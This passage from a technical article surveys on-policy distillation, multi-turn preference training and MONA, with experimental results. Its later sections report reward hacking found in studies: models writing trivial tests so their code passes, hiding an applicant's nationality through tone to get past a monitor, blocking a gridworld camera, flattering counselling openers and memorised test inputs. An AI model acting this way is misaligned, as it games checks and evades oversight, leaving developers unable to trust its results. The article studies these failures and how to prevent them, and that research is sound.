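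The future term vanishes when the choice of token doesn't change the expected divergence later in the response. This is always true of the last token, and of every token once the student matches the teacher at all the prefixes it can reach.

Even when the future term isn't zero, dropping it doesn't change the optimum if the student can match its teacher at every prefix, because the teacher itself is then the optimum of both the local and whole-response objectives. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that local updates converge to the teacher when the student stores separate probabilities for each state and never rules out any action.

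If a teacher is the optimal policy for some reward, its probabilities for each token already account for how the rest of the response will affect that reward, so copying it token by token reproduces the best distribution over responses. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen3-8B-Base took 70 steps of reinforcement learning to reach a certain level in mathematics. A fresh copy of the base model, distilled from the trained model, reached the same level in under 10 steps.

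Problems arise when the student can't match the teacher or when training adds another reward. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that local updates on the student's own trajectories are generally not the gradient of any function. In one small example, where the teacher can distinguish two states that look the same to the student, adding a reward makes the updates cycle forever. Penalising each action by the mismatch with the teacher at the next step restores the future term and makes training converge.

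### Less noise in exchange for bias

Fu and colleagues defend dropping the future term on the grounds that it reduces noise. They assume that every log-ratio is at most $B_r$ in size, and that every gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ has length at most $B_s$. The local estimate adds up $T$ products of the two, while the whole-response estimate multiplies one sum of $T$ terms by another:

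$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{local}}) \le T^2 B_r^2 B_s^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{whole}}) \le T^4 B_r^2 B_s^2$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens, the second bound is a million times the first. But both bounds are worst cases, and typical noise can grow much more slowly. If the signals at different positions were independent and averaged zero, the first variance would grow as $T$ and the second as $T^2$.

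The assumption about log-ratios is also optimistic, because a teacher can give a token almost no probability. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) found that the most negative 1% of log-ratios accounted for over 95% of a measure of squared gradient size early in training. With one teacher, ordinary distillation lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average mathematics score from 44.4% to 35.1%. A version that capped the most negative log-ratios and concentrated on tokens where the student was uncertain raised the score to 47.0% instead.

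Fu and colleagues tested the trade-off on a toy problem in which a tiny network learned from two teachers to move along a line to one of two targets. With a discount factor of 0, the network learned to approach both targets in all three runs. With a factor of 1, it often settled in the wrong place, and in several runs the gradients were at least ten times as noisy. Some of this noise may be avoidable, because their formula doesn't subtract a baseline from the future log-ratios.

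*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found the opposite result when distilling a 70-billion-parameter language model into an 8-billion-parameter one. Correct whole-response gradients reduced the whole-response divergence faster than token-level losses, and variance reduction made a large difference. The future term can therefore be worth including despite its noise, at least when the goal is to reduce the divergence itself.

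Both kinds of update depend on the teacher's probabilities being meaningful on text the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab calls the signal "unhackable" because low divergence always means that the teacher gives the behaviour high probability. But Fu and colleagues describe a case in which the student fell into repeating "wait" and the teacher also gave the repeated tokens high probability. Local feedback provides little correction once such a loop has started. The future term may make this worse, because it credits tokens that lead to text on which the two models' probabilities agree.

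Some failures have a simpler cause. The student and teacher can split the same marker into different tokens, so the teacher gives the student's token a low probability even when it would give the marker a high one in its own tokens. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, by distillation and raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2% to 36.4%. Ignoring the mismatched special tokens raised the average to 40.7%. When they instead compared the models on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and used safer sampling of responses, the average reached 41.7%.

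### Learning from several teachers

With several teachers, as mentioned earlier, even a student that can represent any distribution has to look ahead. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* derives the policy that minimises the weighted average of the reverse divergences from all the teachers. If teacher $i$ has weight $w_i$ and next-token probabilities $p_i$, the rule is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{g(a \mid s)\, V(s, a)}{V(s)}, \qquad g(a \mid s) = \prod_i p_i(a \mid s)^{w_i}, \qquad V(s) = \sum_a g(a \mid s)\, V(s, a)$$

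where $V(s, a)$ is the value after adding token $a$, and $V = 1$ for a finished response. With one teacher, the scores $g$ sum to one at every prefix, so $V$ is 1 everywhere and drops out. With several, the scores sum to less than one wherever the teachers disagree. $V(s)$ therefore measures how well they will agree on the rest of the response, and the rule favours tokens that lead to agreement.

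Teachers can agree on how to continue a wrong response. In the paper's example, one teacher, an expert with weight 0.9, chooses the correct first token, "a", 99% of the time, and then chooses "a" 99% of the time at each later step. If the first token is the wrong one, "b", the expert gives each token 50% from then on. A second teacher, with weight 0.1, gives each token 50% everywhere. The two teachers therefore agree completely after the wrong first token but disagree slightly at every step after the right one, and these small disagreements multiply.

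| Response length in tokens | Correct opening, whole-response rule | Correct opening, separate per-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 40 | 85% | 98% |
| 68 | 49% | 98% |
| 100 | 11% | 98% |

The whole-response policy still ranks complete responses exactly as the expert does, with the all-a response on top. The wrong opening is more probable because it leads to an enormous number of responses that are each unlikely but together have a large probability. The separate per-token rule, which normalises $g$ at each prefix and ignores the future term $V$, does better here. The future term is therefore only as useful as the target, and minimising the average divergence is a poor target when one of the teachers is uninformative.

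With geometric averaging, a confidently wrong teacher can also pull the product towards zero by giving the correct response a very small probability. Minimising the forward divergence instead gives an ordinary weighted average of the teachers' response probabilities. If an expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the correct response a probability of 99%, the average is at least 89%, whatever probability the other teacher gives.

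The same mathematics applies to a single teacher if training also keeps the student close to its starting point, because the reference model then acts as another teacher. Suppose the teacher is already optimal for a reward $R$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards that reference model. Giving the teacher weight $w$ and the reference model weight $1 - w$ leads to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_T(y \mid x)^{w}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-w} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(w R(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

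Equal weights therefore have the same effect as doubling the penalty.

### Adding credit for the whole response

Wang and colleagues compute the teacher's feedback for each token but assign credit to the response as a whole. As with a final reward, multiplying every token's gradient by the total $\sum_t r_t$ gives the exact whole-response gradient on average. Their practical method, GR-OPD, changes this in two ways. It replaces the total with a weighted average that gives later tokens less weight, and, like GRPO, it compares responses within a group:

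$$S_i = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_{i,t}}{\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S + \lambda \bar S}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the mean score of the group, and $\lambda$ sets how much of that mean stays in the advantage. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage depends only on differences between the responses' scores.

The experiments used Qwen3 models from 2025, with eight responses per prompt and $\gamma = 0.99$. The students had 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

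| Teacher | Student | Ordinary distillation | GR-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | base | 23.3 | 27.8 |
| 4B instruct | instruct | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| 32B instruct | instruct | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| 4B instruct, thinking mode | base | 8.4 | 29.6 |
| 32B instruct, thinking mode | base | 10.1 | 24.5 |

Ordinary distillation was a weak baseline. Before training, the base student scored 23.1 and the instruct student 33.0, though with different limits on response length. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that student and teacher need compatible reasoning patterns, which fits the two collapses. It also found that the teacher must have abilities new to the student, so a teacher's higher score alone isn't enough.

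The gains don't show that restoring the full future term works. When Wang and colleagues trained directly on the discounted score, without comparing responses, training collapsed in all five pairs. With $\gamma = 1$, responses kept growing and accuracy eventually fell in the three pairs they tested. The researchers suggest that repetitive text can earn better log-ratios than the text before it, so adding more of it raises the average.

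With $\gamma = 0.99$, half of the weight in a long response falls on the first 69 tokens and 95% on the first 300, so the credit is mostly for how the response begins. Later tokens receive the same advantage, but feedback from before a token should roughly average out of that token's update. GR-OPD may help by improving early choices, or by avoiding the damage that ordinary distillation does to later ones. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the ordinary version also lacked the group normalisation.

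### Where the preferences come from

Distillation does not directly use people's comparisons. The student can learn preferences only from a teacher that already acts on them, because of either earlier training or instructions in its context. The student also copies whatever the teacher learned by mistake, such as a habit of writing too much.

In Thinking Machines Lab's clearest example of the first case, the teacher is an earlier version of the student. The company trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts. The IFEval score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. The original model had learned to follow instructions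 partly through reinforcement learning, so distillation restored much of that ability without repeating the training.

In self-distillation, one model plays both roles. As *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes, the teacher is the same model with extra information $c$ in its context, and the student has to manage without it. The feedback for a token is

$$r_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t, c) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

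Often $c$ is a worked solution, but it could also be an instruction such as "answer briefly and admit uncertainty". A student that matched this teacher would behave as if the instruction were always present. REAR uses the same log-ratio to rank responses by a user's stated preference, whereas self-distillation trains the preference into the model. Fu and colleagues cite work from 2026 that trains prompted behaviour into a model in this way. The method relies on the model already following the instruction when given it.

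Putting several examples in the context raises the same problem as using several teachers, since each example leads to a different next-token distribution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds that averaging over example responses favours responses that are already common. It also notes that some similarities between a response and the examples are visible only over the whole text, so a token-level teacher can miss them.

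Variety can also shrink with an ordinary teacher. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3-8B teacher was substantially uncertain at 18.5% of its tokens, while its student was that uncertain at only 6.8% of its own. Adding the forward divergence wherever the teacher was uncertain preserved more of the variety and raised the share of mathematics problems that students solved within eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

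Most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. The GR-OPD study and the study by Jin and colleagues tested only mathematics. Ko and colleagues added visual reasoning and tool use, Fu and colleagues added simulated household tasks and online shopping, and Piskorz and colleagues used medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The instruction-following experiment comes closest to preference alignment, but its benchmark, IFEval, checks only requirements that software can verify, such as a word limit. It doesn't measure whether people prefer the student's responses, or whether matching the teacher token by token preserves the qualities people judge over a whole response.

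## How long an episode should be

In the methods described so far, an episode is one response. But people often want something that takes several exchanges, such as a finished essay or a working program, and the response that looks best by itself may not be the one that best helps produce it. Developers can extend the episode to a whole conversation or task, so that early responses get credit for what they lead to. That credit can also reward a model for manipulating its own evaluation, which is the main safety argument for keeping episodes short.

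### A clarifying question over two turns

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that when users ask when the football season starts, 60% mean American football and 40% mean soccer. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering about American football scores 0.6 on average. Asking which sport the user means subtracts 0.1 from the score because it takes the user's time.

| What the score covers | Direct answer | Clarifying question |
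|---|---|---|
| First response only | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Both turns, second response always right | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Both turns, second response right half the time | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A policy trained only on the first response learns to answer directly. Over both turns, asking the user a question first is better than answering directly if the second response is right more than 70% of the time. An annotator who looks ahead, as the regret model assumes, could credit the question properly, but would have to guess how the user will reply and how well the model will use the reply.

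*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) replaced this guess with a simulation. Each simulated user had one intended answer in mind, and a question's score was the share of users who got their answer in the next response. The three models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. After supervised training to ask questions, Llama 3 8B had an answer score (F1) of 31.5. Further training with DPO lowered the score to 30.9 when an ordinary reward model ranked the questions, but raised it to 36.5 when they were ranked by simulated outcomes. The other two models also scored about 4.5 points higher with simulated outcomes than with the reward model.

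Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that chose whether to ask or answer directly scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the choice was made at random with the same overall rate of asking.

### Training on whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, moved the comparison to the end of the conversation. In their main test, a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student without being told how the student prefers to learn. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, supplied the preferences in place of people. The trained models were T5 models with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, now long outdated.

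The baseline was RLHF on single responses, with labels that already accounted for each response's effect on the conversation. Gemini Ultra, the judge, chose RLHF on whole conversations over this baseline in 82% of comparisons for the larger model, but in only 55% for the smaller one. A variant of Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) beat the baseline in 95% of comparisons for the larger model and 72% for the smaller one. MTPO doesn't need a Bradley-Terry score because it looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Gemini Ultra also produced the training labels, so these results show how well each method fits its preferences, not people's.

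Shani and colleagues also tried labelling single responses by finishing the conversation after each one and comparing the endings. RLHF on whole conversations still won 59% of comparisons against this version, with a smaller model as the judge. They suggest that such estimates become biased as the policy changes. In the football example, a question worth 0.4 at the start of training may be worth 0.9 once the model has learned to use the reply.

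Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, avoid outdated estimates by simulating the next few turns during training, with the current model writing the responses and GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward for a response is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The method resembles VinePPO, with turns in place of reasoning steps.

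The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B (2024). The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with online DPO.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: problems solved (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: problems solved (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
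| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's reported 18.5% gain in task performance is relative, and the table shows absolute gains over prompting of 2 to 4 points. The large rise in interactivity is less surprising, because the training reward included it. An experiment on documents is a better test of the longer horizon. Applying the same measures to the immediate response alone did worse than looking one to three turns ahead.

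In a study where 201 people each wrote a document with an AI assistant over at least eight turns, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. But some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate test, it was more willing to ask for clarification, even when asking was unnecessary. It asked on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

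### Why a turn isn't just a long token

A response can be treated as a single action, but treating a whole conversation that way would mean choosing every response before seeing any of the user's replies. For example, a script that asks which sport the user means and then answers about American football whatever the user replies would score 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a policy that uses the reply. Shani and colleagues describe token generation as the special case in which nothing outside the policy adds text between actions.

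As noted earlier, the recursion for the best policy has to take an ordinary average over replies that the policy doesn't control. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives the multi-turn version, which for a next user message $u$ is

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_m \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[V^*(s, m, u)\big]\right)$$

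Here $m$ is a complete response, and the value of a finished conversation is its reward.

Suppose half the users who get a clarifying question leave, which scores −0.1, and the other half clarify and get the right answer, which scores 0.9. Asking then scores 0.4 on average, while answering directly scores 0.6. If the reference model asks half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy asks 12% of the time. Applying the whole-response formula to entire conversations would average $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the user's replies, and the policy would ask 91% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) calls this kind of method risk-seeking.

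DPO has a related problem. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) points out that the normalising constant depends on the state, so it no longer cancels over several turns. For tokens, the same dependence is harmless because the intermediate values cancel in the sum. User messages leave something over:

$$\sum_j \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(m_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_j \mid s_j)} = R - V^*(s_1) - \sum_{j \ge 2} \Big(V^*(s_j) - \mathbb{E}_u\big[V^*(s_j)\big]\Big)$$

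The last sum measures luck: how much better the user's messages were than the average message at that point. In the example, a conversation in which the user clarifies has a reward 0.3 higher than a direct answer, but it scores 0.2 lower by the best policy's log-ratios. The difference of 0.5 is the luck of getting a helpful reply. This luck partly averages out over many comparisons, but the formula that makes DPO exact for single responses no longer holds.

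### Updating the last turn first

Long episodes also make credit assignment harder, because one final reward has to train more decisions. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) states that there is no universal rule for how much noise the extra length adds. It cites one study in which agents trained on sparse rewards settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn as one action and updates the turns in reverse order. The method samples several attempts at each task and computes each attempt's advantage over the group's average. It first updates the responses in the last turn. It then multiplies each attempt's advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of its last response, updates the turn before, and continues back to the first. The method therefore trains each earlier turn with the later turns already improved.

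In the football example, suppose the second response is right half the time, and an ideal update makes it always right. The ratio is then 2 for conversations with a right answer and 0 for the others. Weighting the old conversations by these ratios raises the average score for asking from 0.4 to 0.9, so the update to the first turn favours asking without any new samples.

Hu and colleagues prove that this reverse order converges to the best policy for the whole interaction, in an idealised setting they call a multi-turn contextual bandit. In their notation, each response depends on the initial task and the earlier responses, and the environment's replies are implicit. The proof treats each turn as a separate agent with its own policy, but in practice all turns share one set of weights. Updating the first turn can therefore change the policy already learned for the last turn, so the guarantee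 doesn't directly apply.

The experiments used two benchmarks in which a model completes tasks by calling software tools, with at most ten steps per attempt. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | Qwen3-14B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2 | 30.2 |
| PPO | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| GSPO | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| SeeUPO | 53.1 | 60.8 |

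Reverse order also did better than the other update orders that Hu and colleagues tried. The gains are large, and all the methods used the same number of samples. However, software checked whether each task was complete, so the results are weak evidence about conversations where the goal is to satisfy people's preferences.

### Approval without credit for outcomes

A reward for the final outcome leaves the steps before it unconstrained, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes. An early step can then earn credit by making later rewards easier to get in ways the developers never intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose the action $a$ in state $s$ by maximising different quantities:

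$$\text{ordinary: } r(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

$V(s')$ is the return the policy receives from the next state onward. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the action's consequences. The policy can still learn multi-step plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

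A step here is much larger than a token; Farquhar and colleagues give a turn of dialogue or a single web request as natural examples. All the tokens within a step share credit for its reward as usual, and credit is cut off only between steps. RLHF on single responses is already close to this if annotators consider how each response will help later. Knox and colleagues proposed this zero-discount reading of chatbot training.

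Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments. In each comparison, the two methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far back they assigned credit for a reward.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward during training, but its code did better on high-quality tests that were hidden from it.

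In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, changing the nationality had no such effect on the decisions, which were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

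The third was a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view with a box and then push two boxes in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the released data from a version with a neural network and found that ordinary training led to this exploit in 91.5% of episodes and MONA in none. MONA completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

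### What short horizons cost

In these environments, the reward lost by using MONA came from exploits, so losing it did no harm. Elsewhere, using MONA could mean losing real ability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues consider the risks from today's systems limited, and recommend more monitoring for them instead of MONA.

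The quality of the approval also limits performance. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the grid environment, the agent needed to plan more steps ahead to finish the task reliably. Planning too far ahead brought the camera exploit back, so an intermediate horizon worked best.

Checking what an action leads to can improve approval, but it can also undo the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by having a frozen copy of the model decide on the loan. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. CollabLLM's simulated conversations provide similar feedback. From them, a model learns that a question will lead to a better result later, but it would also learn any way of steering the simulated user towards a higher score.

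Heath tried replacing exact approval in the grid environment with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and exploits. The best version had no exploits, but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate probably reflects too little training. The absence of exploits is also weak evidence of safety, because the agent had hardly learned to do anything.

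### Evidence on exploits from 2026

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing code that contains the expected test results. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show how serious these exploits can be. They trained the 2026 model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write single responses in counselling conversations, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of responses that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

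A longer episode might have helped, because the reward model would receive the earlier responses and could penalise the repetition. Baldo and colleagues tested this with a simulated patient and up to four responses per episode. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment shows that more turns don't repair a faulty reward model, but it doesn't test a reward based on people's judgement of the whole conversation, because the episode's reward was the average of the scores for the separate responses. A second model that looked for exploits during training and added penalties for them did help.

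Evidence from programming suggests that longer tasks leave more room for exploits. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests for separate features and withheld other tests that combined them. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap between scores on the two sets grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary failures to make features work together. The study varied the length of the task, not the horizon over which training assigned credit, and program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

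Better checks can contain the problem. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, agents attempted an exploit in at least one run on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but none of the attempts earned a reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work, so any training method that rewards efficiency could favor them.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. By that standard, a large program is too big a step if the only check is to test its features separately. In the counselling experiment, the reward model could not reliably judge even one response under sustained training, so shortening the episode further would not have solved the problem.
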